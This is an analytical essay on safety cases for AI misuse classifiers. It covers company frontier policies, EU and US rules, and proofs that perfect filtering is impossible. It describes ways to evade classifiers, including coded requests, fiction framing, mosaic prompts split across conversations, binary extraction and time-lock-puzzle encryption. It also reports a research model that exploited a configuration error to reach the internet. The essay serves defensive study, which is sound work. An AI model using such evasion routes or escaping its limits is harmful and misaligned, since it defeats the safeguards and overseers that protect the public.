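# Safety cases for AI classifiers whose failure modes cannot all be listed

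## What is a safety case, and what must it say about a classifier?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants, oil platforms and aircraft. Since 2024, AI researchers and companies have applied the idea to the most capable AI models, which might help someone build a chemical or biological weapon or attack a computer network. A common safeguard against such misuse is a classifier, a separate model that screens requests to an AI system, or its answers, and blocks or reroutes those it classifies as harmful.

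Classifiers sometimes fail, for example because a user words a harmful request to look innocent or a software fault leaves some customers' traffic unscreened. Each way for harmful content to get through is a failure mode, and nobody can list them all in advance. A developer who relies on a classifier therefore needs an argument that also covers failures nobody has found.

### Origins and parts

*Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002) traces the practice to Britain's Nuclear Installations Act 1965, under which a nuclear plant needs a licence that requires an adequate safety case. Chemical plants came under similar rules in 1984, after an explosion at Flixborough killed 28 people and a disaster at Seveso in Italy prompted a European directive. The offshore oil industry resisted safety cases until 1988, when 167 men died on the Piper Alpha platform and the inquiry that followed endorsed them. Under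 all these rules, the operator, who knows the installation best, writes the case, and an independent regulator challenges it.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objective, or top claim, states what "safe enough" means, for example that the yearly chance of causing an event that kills a thousand people or more is below one in ten million. The argument breaks this into sub-claims which, if all true, imply the top claim. Evidence, such as test results, supports the lowest-level sub-claims. The scope specifies the conditions under which the case holds: the model, the safeguards, who has access, the time period and the assumptions. The developer has the burden of proof, so a reader starts by assuming that the system is unsafe. Showing that the developer followed good practice isn't enough, because the top claim is about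 outcomes.

Most problems in a safety case arise in the steps between claims. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) rely mainly on two kinds of step. Decomposition splits a broad claim into narrower ones, which must together cover everything in the broad claim. Substitution replaces a claim about the world with a claim about a test, and it works only if the test resembles the world. For example, a developer might argue that a classifier is hard to evade because fifty hired testers failed to evade it. This substitution holds only if the testers were at least as able and as determined as the people who will attack the real system. Goemans and colleagues write such conditions into the case as side-claims so that a reviewer can examine them. They also record defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, its evidence or the step between them.

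Accepting a safety case does not certify that the system is safe. *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, describes acceptance as a professional judgement that "does not mean that the installation is safe".

Safety engineers also prefer to remove a hazard if possible. Otherwise they reduce its likelihood or severity, then decide whether to accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with all safeguards in place (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). A developer who filters dangerous material out of a model's training data tries to remove the hazard. A classifier only reduces the risk, because the model behind it can still do the dangerous thing.

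### How a classifier sits around a model

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the basic arrangement at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. An input classifier reads each request, and an output classifier reads the answer while the main model is still writing it. At every token (a word or a piece of one), the output classifier scores how likely the finished answer is to be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off once the score passes a set threshold. The researchers trained both classifiers on artificial examples generated from a written list of allowed and forbidden subjects, such as explaining high-school chemistry (allowed) and purifying restricted chemicals (forbidden).

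An output classifier that sees only the answer can miss harmful content written in a code whose key is in the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, therefore describes a classifier that reads the answer together with the request. The first version needed about 50% more compute than the older pair. To reduce this, the developers added a lighter classifier that reads every exchange first and passes roughly one in ten to a stronger classifier that needs more compute. A flag at the first stage doesn't cause a refusal, so the developers can tolerate more false positives there.

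After the final flag, the system may refuse the request or hand it to a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, classifiers check every user request to Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, along with everything else the model reads, such as files and web search results. A request that sets off the cybersecurity classifiers may go to the older Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports a similar arrangement for Claude Fable 5, where a flagged prompt never reached the model. Rerouting makes a false alarm less annoying, since the user still gets an answer. However, the safety case must then include an argument that the weaker model's answers to flagged requests are safe enough.

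The threshold is the developer's main dial. The requests and scores below are invented, but they show how it works.

| Request | Harmful? | Score | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why is it dangerous to mix bleach and ammonia? | No | 0.10 | pass | pass | pass |
| Weapon question in code, with kitchen ingredients standing for chemicals | Yes | 0.15 | pass | pass | pass |
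| History of the ban on chemical weapons | No | 0.20 | pass | pass | pass |
| Weapon recipe, framed as a scene in a novel | Yes | 0.40 | pass | pass | block |
| Nurse asking how to treat nerve-agent poisoning | No | 0.45 | pass | pass | block |
| Student asking how to purify a legal pesticide | No | 0.65 | pass | block | block |
| How to buy a restricted chemical without a licence | Yes | 0.70 | pass | block | block |
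| Plain request for a nerve-agent recipe | Yes | 0.97 | block | block | block |
| **Misses / false alarms** | | | **3 / 0** | **2 / 1** | **1 / 2** |

A miss is a harmful request or answer that the classifier lets through. In this example, each step down in the threshold removes one miss and adds one false alarm. A developer may deliberately set the threshold low to catch the recipe in the novel, accepting that the classifier will also block the nurse's question. The probably harmless requests blocked this way are a safety margin. Catching the coded question, however, would take a threshold below 0.15, and a threshold of 0.12 would also block three of the four harmless requests. Fixing an error like this requires a better classifier, because no sensible threshold would catch the request.

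Any given classifier faces this trade-off, but research can improve both sides at once. The version that Sharma and colleagues judged fit for deployment raised refusals on Anthropic's live traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The final system of Cunningham and colleagues flagged only 0.05% of requests and also held up better against people trying to get past it.

A safety case needs the miss rate, which is harder to measure than the false-alarm rate. Almost all ordinary traffic is harmless, so the share of traffic flagged is roughly the false-alarm rate. Misses are not flagged, so a developer cannot count them this way. Cunningham and colleagues could set their thresholds to refuse 0.1% of a standard collection of chatbot conversations, but they could not similarly set a miss rate against attackers who have not yet appeared.

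### When the classifier matters at all

For some models, the safety case doesn't need to make any claims about a classifier. Goemans and colleagues wrote their template for an inability argument, which claims that a model cannot do some harmful thing "even absent any safeguards". The evidence comes from testing the model without safeguards. In their cyber example, the tests include capture-the-flag exercises, which measure hacking skills, and the developer tries to show that the model does not enable a non-expert to perform like a more skilled attacker. If that is true, the conclusion holds even if a classifier catches nothing.

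In the other argument, the developer accepts that the model is capable of causing harm and argues that the safeguards contain it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical assistant that tests have shown would give real help towards large-scale harm, so its developer can no longer argue inability. Classifiers help keep the risk down, alongside training the model to refuse, identity checks, account bans and payments to people who report holes in the safeguards. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, from the UK AI Security Institute, mentions an alternative, which is to argue that society can absorb the new capability, for example by hardening critical infrastructure against cyberattack.

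A developer can test for inability with the model alone. An argument from safeguards also depends on who is trying to get past them, so it needs a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, by what route and with what resources. Clymer and colleagues assume a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. Sharma and colleagues also have non-experts in mind, and reason that to make a weapon, such a person would need reliable answers, because they could not check them, and detailed help with nearly all of the many steps.

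For that reason, they concentrate on universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak is an input written to make an AI system give help that its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak is one technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain, and it gives the novice something close to a model with no safeguards. Developers try to find such techniques before real attackers do by using a red team, which consists of people or programs whose job is to get past the safeguards.

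The threat model is easy to overlook, but the safety case relies heavily on it because it allows a developer to treat a single leaked answer as tolerable. If the real attacker is a trained chemist who lacks one step, one ordinary jailbreak is enough, and evidence about universal jailbreaks is irrelevant. Clymer and colleagues address this by making the threat model a separate claim, on which the rest of their case depends. They claim that the assistant can pose the risk in question only by helping novices along one particular pathway.

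### Closing the list or leaving it open

In a traditional safety case, the operator identifies the hazards, shows a control for each, and argues that the list is complete. In Britain, regulation 16 of *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* requires the safety case to demonstrate that "all hazards with the potential to cause a major accident have been identified", but limits this to what the operator could reasonably address when submitting the case. Engineers know that completeness is hard to establish. The sample argument that Feakins and colleagues draw up for an AI system has a separate element for confidence that its list of hazardous events is complete.

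This is demanding but reasonable on an oil platform, because there is a finite amount of equipment, decades of accident reports describe how it fails, and gas does not adapt to safety measures. A developer could try the same with a classifier by listing ways around it, such as translation, role-play and riddles, with a fix for each. But somebody would then have to sign a statement that the list is complete. Buhl and colleagues consider it "virtually impossible" to assess every risk scenario one by one for a general-purpose system in open-ended use.

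Goemans and colleagues partly allow for attacks that cannot be listed in advance. They divide cyber risk into conventional attacks, which they enumerate and test, and novel ones, which they do not expect anyone to foresee. For novel attacks, they offer evidence that the developer will monitor for them, revise the safety case when one appears, and respond effectively. Feakins and colleagues object that this part of the case rests a claim directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. They present this as a fault of notation, but it seems more serious. Good monitoring shows that the developer would notice a new kind of attack. To conclude that the risk is acceptable, the template also needs a premise about how much damage happens before anyone notices, which it lacks.

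An argument with an open list has to supply that premise as a bound, a limit that applies to failures whether or not anyone has named them. For example, the bound might be that a person who fits the threat model will need at least a given number of weeks to find and use a way past the classifier, whatever ways exist. Similarly, someone buying a safe does not need a list of every way to open it if they know how long a skilled thief takes. The bound is only as good as the people who tried to get past the classifier, and it does not show what to repair. The developer therefore still lists the known failure modes, fixes and retests each one, and relies on the bound for the rest.

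### The chain of claims

For a classifier guarding a capable model, the argument comes down to four claims and a conclusion:

1. The classifier runs on all relevant traffic.
2. It is hard to evade.
3. Evading it costs enough to deter attackers or delay them.
4. The developer finds failures and fixes them in time.
5. So the residual risk stays below a set threshold.

The example safety case of Clymer and colleagues has much the same skeleton.

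The first claim is the closest to a traditional list, because the company built the routes to its model and can, in principle, check them all. If there is a coverage gap, where traffic reaches the model without passing through the classifier, the classifier's quality is irrelevant. The claim also has to cover what happens after the classifier flags something. When Sharma and colleagues invited outsiders to attack their prototype, one report looked at first like a universal jailbreak. The classifier had caught the harmful answers, but a programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens afterwards.

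Claims 2 and 3 sound similar but need different evidence. A red team can measure difficulty. Cunningham and colleagues report that only one attack got answers to every target question past their first combined classifier, and that it took 100 hours to find. Whether 100 hours is enough to deter an attacker depends on the attacker. It would deter someone acting on a whim, but it is a small commitment for someone prepared to spend a year. The third claim therefore needs evidence about attackers' patience and their other options, which testing the classifier cannot provide.

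Delay helps only if the developer uses it, which is the subject of the fourth claim. Clymer and colleagues allow one month to bring rising risk back down, a figure they call an arbitrary placeholder. A classifier that takes weeks to evade can be good enough if repairs are quick but too weak if they are slow, so these claims can partly compensate for each other, though none can compensate for traffic that the classifier never sees.

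The remaining element is the threshold, which Clymer and colleagues express as a number, the expected harm from the deployment. Goemans and colleagues declined to use a number in 2024, arguing that nobody could yet evaluate such numbers reliably for advanced AI and that a figure would make the methods look more rigorous than they were. Both positions are defensible, but a case with an incomplete list of failure modes probably needs some numbers, because it has to put a bound on some quantity, however rough. Under regulation, the regulator usually chooses the threshold, as Buhl and colleagues note. Where developers choose it themselves, Buhl and colleagues want reviewers to assess that choice as well.

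## What do company frameworks and public rules ask the argument to show?

The operator of an oil platform writes its safety case for a regulator who can refuse it, but AI developers mostly write theirs to a standard they set themselves. In 2023 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, proposed that leading companies adopt frontier safety policies, which are rules for keeping the risks of their most capable models acceptable. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies that have one. California and the European Union have since added rules, but these largely require a company to write such a policy, publish it and follow it. What a company must show therefore depends heavily on the wording of its own policy, and the policies leave much about classifiers unspecified.

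### When a company has to make the argument

Under each of these policies, a company tests a new model for dangerous abilities and, once the model crosses a capability threshold, must show that its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds. A model is High in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice (anyone with a basic technical background in the field) meaningful help in making a known threat. It is Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could be connected to laboratory equipment and produce a biological threat without human help. Both levels require safeguards before release, but Critical also requires them during development, when a classifier that screens customers' requests is no use.

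In April 2025, OpenAI had not yet specified safeguards for Critical models, and its rule was to halt further development of any such model until it had. The rule was first tested in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be Critical for cybersecurity. The company set stricter security requirements, let the Astra work that met them continue and kept much of the rest paused. It also wrote that it needed a broader approach than the current framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the first at that level. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

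### How strong the argument has to be

OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It puts no number on "sufficiently". Staff compile a Safeguards Report, which sets out the ways the harm could come about, the safeguards against each, how well those safeguards work, the residual risk, and any notable limitations of the information. They also choose how to measure each safeguard's efficacy and what threshold it should reach, so the argument may well include numbers that OpenAI picks case by case.

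The framework gives three example claims about malicious users. The first is that users cannot get the dangerous capability out of the model, for example because it refuses and resists jailbreaks (robustness). The second is that if they do, monitoring will catch them before the harm grows too large. The third is that the people with access can be trusted. Robustness and monitoring correspond roughly to the claims that a classifier is hard to evade and that the developer fixes failures in time. The framework gives no example claim that the safeguards run on all relevant traffic.

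OpenAI's wording for robustness, that users "cannot" do something, is also too strong for testing to establish. Tests can show only that particular people failed to do it with the time and tools they had.

Anthropic chose a weaker claim that evidence could support. Anthropic (2026) describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary, and version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, was still current on 2 December. One of the policy's industry-wide recommendations is that developers make a strong case that their measures are hard to get around reliably and sustainably by jailbreaking. Under this wording, the argument can survive a single leaked answer, which isn't reliable, or a jailbreak that works only until the developer notices and closes it, which isn't sustained. The recommended standard is higher where attackers have more resources. The recommendation doesn't define how hard jailbreaking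 must be, or how long a jailbreak must last to count as sustained.

A recommendation is also weaker than a condition for release. Anthropic must report how its situation compares with the recommendations, which it does in periodic risk reports. The first of these, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), justifies the company's continued development and deployment by a "societal cost-benefit test". This top claim differs from OpenAI's. If the expected benefits were large enough, a deployment could pass Anthropic's test with a residual risk that OpenAI's standard, read literally, would rule out.

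The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework explicitly requires a "safety case" for the safeguards on any model that reaches a critical capability level. General release requires a corporate governance body to find the case adequate. The framework gives no measure of adequacy, so it requires an argument without setting the level of proof it must meet.

xAI, which makes the Grok models, did give a number. Its risk management framework of August 2025 set a ceiling on answers to restricted queries of fewer than one in twenty. Anyone with the test set can check this, which is more than one can say for "sufficiently" or "adequate". But someone has to write the test queries, so the number describes only attacks that somebody has already thought of. It also isn't very demanding if an attacker can keep trying. With a 5% chance of success on each attempt, and attempts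 that are independent of each other, an attacker has a 64% chance of at least one success in twenty tries.

### Who decides whether the argument succeeds

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own leaders, reviews the safeguards first. It can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose changes. OpenAI's leadership then makes the final decision, which a board committee oversees. The framework provides for outsiders to test the safeguards if OpenAI considers this warranted and good testers are available. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), by November 2026 outside parties were testing OpenAI's most capable models and their protections against misuse. The framework gives these testers no power to stop a release.

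The same people can also lower the standard. If a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor.

This is defensible because a safeguard can only prevent uplift, the increase in an attacker's chance of success that comes from access to the AI system. If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, a stricter classifier prevents little. However, if every company reasons this way, each can truthfully report that it adds almost nothing to the risk while the total becomes unacceptable. To address this, Anthropic reports two levels of risk: what its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems, and what the risk would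 be if every developer had similar models and practices. The second is the better test of a classifier because it doesn't look lower when competitors are careless.

### What the policies do about failures nobody has found

Under OpenAI's framework, staff first list the plausible ways the harm could happen in a given deployment, then match safeguards to each one. This is the traditional method from the oil industry. The framework has no step for arguing that the list is complete.

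OpenAI is more careful about unknowns when it measures what a model can do. It treats any one-time capability test as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to draw abilities out of a model. The same reasoning applies to a classifier. If a red team finds three jailbreaks in a month, at least three exist, and attackers will know more tricks next month. The body of the framework has no matching rule for safeguard tests, though it does commit OpenAI to review its safeguards on "reasonable evidence" that they aren't working as expected. That helps with failures that leave a trace, but classifiers often miss things without leaving one.

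Anthropic has instead worked on strengthening its search for jailbreaks. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as completed on 6 October. The company built an automated red-teaming system and compared the system's findings with those from bounties on the company's biological weapons classifiers between April and September.

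A stronger search gives a firmer bound on unlisted failure modes. Anthropic said it set the goal because it may have to stop attackers more sophisticated than its existing tests can simulate, eventually including state-sponsored teams. Matching several hundred bounty hunters is a useful step towards that, but it doesn't show how a state-sponsored team would fare.

### OpenAI's safeguards for training and internal use

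In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, OpenAI began to apply the idea of a safety case to training as well as release. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for successful behaviour. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company doubts that such a case can yet be as rigorous as one for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody has dealt with before.

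The post is about models that misbehave during training, so it sets no standard for a classifier that screens the public. The events around it are still relevant because OpenAI also uses classifiers to monitor its own models. In July 2026, a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, showed that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models. OpenAI disclosed in August that, until the incident, it had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. That ranking of risks sounded reasonable, but it left some training and other use of models with tools unmonitored.

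OpenAI then extended the monitoring and changed what staff do when they are unsure about an alert. Lightweight classifiers now inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more compute. After a highest-priority alert, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This rule applies the burden of proof of a safety case to a single alert. The whole system adds roughly 20% to the compute used by the work it covers.

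OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes defences at stages from research to public release, including safeguards that block dangerous actions and monitoring that detects them. According to EconoTimes, models and their safeguards must pass a safety review before each new stage. EconoTimes also describes a system called Control Room, which can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. If Control Room becomes unavailable, the most capable research models also stop producing output.

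That last feature is more relevant to unlisted failures than anything in the policies. Engineers call such a design fail-safe. Nobody has to list the reasons Control Room might go down, because every outage has the same harmless result. A developer could apply the rule to a public classifier by releasing no answer until the classifier has returned a verdict on it. This would deal with many coverage gaps at once, but it wouldn't help when a running classifier gives the wrong verdict. The rule also works only if the system detects that the safeguard is down. Configuration errors posed a similar problem for OpenAI in September, when its monitors caught a research model exploiting one to gain limited internet access. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

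### What the public rules add

The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and a code of practice published in July 2025 gives companies a way to comply. Its safety and security chapter requires safeguards that are sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking. Companies must also decide in advance what risk is acceptable and leave a safety margin, which here means an allowance for error, not the band of harmless requests that a classifier blocks on purpose. This margin must reflect uncertainty about the safeguards, including the chance that someone will bypass or disable them. That comes close to requiring an allowance for unlisted failure modes, though the code lets each company decide how large it should be.

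OpenAI's response to the new laws shows how much discretion they leave to companies. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices line up with those laws. The *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to recording why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". In safety cases, these conditions are called defeaters, and recording them is good practice, but the record won't include failures that nobody could foresee. A safety margin could make up for this, but OpenAI's only example of one concerns capability. It has treated models as crossing a capability threshold when it could not rule that out. It gives no example of a margin for a classifier that turns out to be weaker than the tests suggested.

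For models under the EU rules, OpenAI will update its report to regulators if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risk has been materially undermined, for example by a serious incident. It will also consider an update for its most capable models every six months. The board of its Irish subsidiary oversees the risk for EU purposes.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess catastrophic risks, apply safeguards and use outsiders to check whether the safeguards work. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about these risks. The law sets no robustness standard, so a developer can comply by setting a modest one and meeting it honestly. It mainly penalizes developers that publish a demanding policy and then ignore it.

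These laws lower the level of harm that the argument has to address. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the *Preparedness Framework* starts at thousands of casualties. This matters for classifiers because an attack that kills 50 people might take fewer steps and less help than one that kills thousands, so a jailbreak that works only occasionally may be enough.

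In the United States, the federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. President Trump and several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. In December, Reuters reported in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor" that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls, which would give the auditors a common standard to check against, are due a month later, by 31 January 2027. Under the company policies, the developer judges its own argument, a weakness that outside audits would address. How much the audits help with classifiers will depend on whether the standards require auditors to attack the safeguards or only to confirm that the paperwork exists.

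### The UK institute's five steps

The most practical public guidance on this question comes from AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, which has no power to enforce it. Its *Principles for Safeguard Evaluation* divide the work into five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, against which attackers and under what assumptions.
2. Describe the safeguards that will achieve it.
3. Collect and document evidence that they are sufficient.
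4. Plan how to reassess them after deployment.
5. Justify the conclusion that the evidence and the plan are together good enough.

Unlike the phrase "sufficiently minimize", the first step requires the developer to name the attacker before testing begins. Otherwise a company could run its tests first and then say it was only worried about the attackers who failed. The fourth and fifth steps make later reassessment part of the argument for release, which suits this kind of safeguard because some of its failures will be discovered during use.

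The steps don't include a pass mark. AISI says a key remaining challenge for evaluators is knowing which measures of a safeguard's efficacy to use and what thresholds correspond to a given level of risk. It helped write the example safety case of Clymer and colleagues partly to show one way of doing this. AISI also acknowledges that "we can't yet write full and correct safety cases" for frontier AI. The open problems it lists include how to specify the top claim and how to quantify confidence in an argument. Companies and lawmakers have filled much the same gaps with words like "sufficient" and "appropriate". This vagueness is convenient for companies, but it probably also exists because nobody yet knows what the thresholds should be.

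| Source of the standard | What the developer must show or do | Who judges | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe harm | Internal advisory group, then company leadership | How much is sufficient; how far to trust safeguard tests |
| Anthropic, industry recommendation | A strong case that jailbreaking is hard to do reliably and sustainably | Anthropic compares itself in its risk reports | How hard, and for how long |
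| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | An adequate safety case before general release | Corporate governance body | What makes a case adequate |
| xAI, risk management framework | Answers to fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries | xAI | Performance on attacks outside the test set |
| EU code of practice | Robustness under adversarial pressure, with a margin for error | The company, which reports to EU regulators | The size of the margin |
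| California's SB 53 | A published framework that the company follows | The company; the state enforces the law | Any level of robustness |
| White House accord | Internal safety teams and outside auditors | Outside auditors | Minimum standards, due 31 January 2027 |
| AISI, five steps | A stated requirement, evidence, and a plan for reassessment | The developer or an outside evaluator | The pass mark |

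## Why can a classifier's failure modes not all be listed?

A list of failure modes can be complete only if there is a finite set of things to inspect. For a classifier, the routes by which requests reach the model are finite, but the range of things people might type is not. How complete the list can be therefore depends on where the failures arise. The examples below are invented.

| Failure | Example | Can inspection list it? |
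|---|---|---|
| Ordinary miss | A plainly worded question about a toxin scores just below the threshold | No |
| Deliberate evasion | An attacker writes the question in code | No |
| Harm that the written rules omit | The rules cover nerve agents but not a newly discovered toxin | Partly, by checking the rules against experts' knowledge |
| Split project | Someone asks for the parts of a harmful program in separate conversations | No |
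| Coverage gap | A setting exempts one group of customers from screening | Yes, in principle |
| Drift | A new model can answer questions that its predecessor got wrong | The changes, but not all their effects |

A classifier misses some requests even when nobody is trying to deceive it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible requests of 20 tokens. Most are gibberish, but there are still too many sensible ones to check. Developers also can't find all the errors by inspecting the classifier, because it consists of a vast number of learned numerical settings. They can only test a sample of requests and estimate how often the classifier fails on the rest. Deliberate evasion is harder to cover because attackers look for requests that the sample left out.

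A classifier can also fail while working as its developer intended. Sharma and colleagues based their training examples on a written list of forbidden subjects. If such a list omits a dangerous subject, tests built from it will omit that subject too, and the classifier can get a perfect score. Outside experts can check the list, and for weapons this may work fairly well. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, is open to the idea that making a biological weapon involves a fixed set of bottlenecks and pathways that somebody could list. But even a complete list of the steps towards a weapon wouldn't include every way of asking about each step.

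Some coverage gaps are deliberate. Anthropic lets some users work with models whose output its classifiers don't restrict, and a safety case can list and justify each exemption. Accidental gaps also lie in settings and code that the company controls, but somebody has to look in the right place to find them.

Drift can be only partly listed. Anthropic's *voluntary commitments* include regular updates to its classifiers based on how people use its models. Any developer can keep a full record of such changes, but not of all their effects. For example, if a new model correctly answers a chemistry question that its predecessor got wrong, a request that was safe to let through becomes a miss, although neither the request nor the classifier has changed.

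### Can any filter judge a text by its meaning?

Better training reduces many of these failures, but Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that it cannot eliminate them in filters that judge a text by its meaning. They begin with Rice's theorem (1953), which applies to any property of what programs do, such as stealing passwords, that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has that property. Since language models can write programs, no filter can correctly sort all their possible output into harmful and harmless.

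Rice's theorem is about idealised computers with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that it doesn't strictly apply to real ones. They therefore prove a second result for texts of limited length, which rests on three assumptions:

- The model can apply any reversible code that a user describes.
- A harmful text remains harmful in coded form if the recipient can decode it.
- The filter sees only the model's answer and doesn't know which codes the user knows.

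Suppose a filter permits the sentence "The roses need water" and forbids a weapon recipe. Some reversible code turns the recipe into that sentence. The user might know the code, so the sentence could be the recipe in encoded form, and a filter that must never let harmful content through has to forbid it. The same reasoning applies to every other permitted text, so such a filter has to forbid everything. The only other consistent rule is to permit everything.

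The proof is valid, but the code in this example is strange. A code that turns a long recipe into four words about roses must itself contain the recipe, so a user who knows the code would learn little from the answer. Glukhov and colleagues recognise that a real attacker would need a general code, such as a cipher, that works without advance knowledge of the answer. The attacker would also have to describe the code to the model. A filter that reads the request together with the answer, like the one Cunningham and colleagues built, also receives that description. Glukhov and colleagues say their strict result doesn't cover such filters.

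They do expect filters of this kind to remain vulnerable to what they call mosaic prompts, which split a harmful project into separate requests. In their example, someone who wants a keylogger, a program that secretly records what a victim types, asks for three things in separate conversations: a company email that invites the reader to download an attachment, a function that saves keystrokes to a file, and a function that emails a file to a remote server. Each request has innocent uses, and a filter that checks one conversation at a time never processes the three together.

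This attack works only for someone who knows which parts to request and how to assemble them. Glukhov and colleagues point out that a model can safely output single letters, because a user who knew how to arrange them into a forbidden text would already have that text. Mosaic prompts therefore help a skilled programmer more than a novice, although a novice may also get the overall plan from the model.

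In the most extreme version, the filter permits only two answers. The attacker lets one stand for 0 and the other for 1, then asks the model for a forbidden text one binary digit at a time. This defeats any output filter that permits more than one answer, if the model can follow the instructions and nothing blocks the requests. But at eight digits per character, a text of 1,000 characters takes 8,000 requests, so the attack is slow and the developer has many chances to notice it.

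### Can a filter be weaker than the model it guards?

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion from cryptography in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. They prove that for some models, no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. They think it is realistic to assume a faster filter, because a filter as powerful as the model would raise the question of how to make the filter itself safe.

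The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. A sender can create such a puzzle quickly, but nobody else can solve it without a long computation, even with many computers working in parallel. In the best-known version, the solver repeatedly squares a number, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by *n*. The sender made *n* by multiplying two secret prime numbers, and knowing them gives the sender a shortcut.

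A toy version uses the primes 7 and 11, so *n* is 77. The solver starts with 2, squares it ten times modulo *n* and gets 16. Squaring ten times is the same as raising 2 to the power of 1,024. The sender knows the primes, so can replace 1,024 with its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. That remainder is 4, and 2⁴ is also 16. With huge primes and billions of squarings, the solver needs a very long time, but the sender still has little to compute.

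An attacker can encrypt a harmful request using the answer to such a puzzle as the key. The encrypted request looks like random digits, which might raise suspicion, so the attacker disguises it as ordinary generated text. Language models write by choosing at random among likely next words. The attacker runs a simple text generator but uses the encrypted digits, instead of random ones, to choose the words, and the result reads like any other text from that generator. The model behind the filter recovers the digits from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle cannot distinguish this prompt from a harmless one.

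The result's weak point is its model, which Ball and colleagues construct to try this decoding on every prompt. An attacker using an ordinary model would have to explain the procedure to it, and the filter could read the explanation. Ball and colleagues concede that their model may be contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses have mattered before. In 2016, thieves took more than $60 million from the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum through a flaw that had looked like a theoretical edge case. That is a good reason to take the result seriously if someone could have tampered with a model's training. Ball and colleagues also prove that even filters slower than the model can fail if the model and the attacker share a secret key.

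Their theorem about answers is stronger in one respect, because it covers filters that run for longer than the model, but it applies only where harm is hard to recognise. In the proof, the harmful content is hidden behind a puzzle that no practical computation can solve, so a novice couldn't read it either. The theorem therefore has little relevance to weapon recipes, which are useful only if the recipient can understand them. It is more relevant to harm that emerges when someone acts on an answer, as in Ball and colleagues' example of a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients.

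All these results concern filters outside the model. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety requires access to the model's internals, and their proofs don't cover classifiers that read a model's internal activity, like those OpenAI uses to monitor its own models. Such a classifier could in principle detect the harmful request after the model has decrypted it, but it might not.

### What the proofs leave open

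Both papers show that perfect filtering is impossible under their assumptions. That rules out a safety case claiming that a classifier lets nothing harmful through, or that users "cannot" get past it. It doesn't rule out a bound on what a particular kind of attacker can do, because neither paper estimates how long a given person would need to get past a given filter. As far as the theorems above show, Clymer and colleagues' novice with less than $30,000 might need two days or two years, and only tests with capable people can narrow that range.

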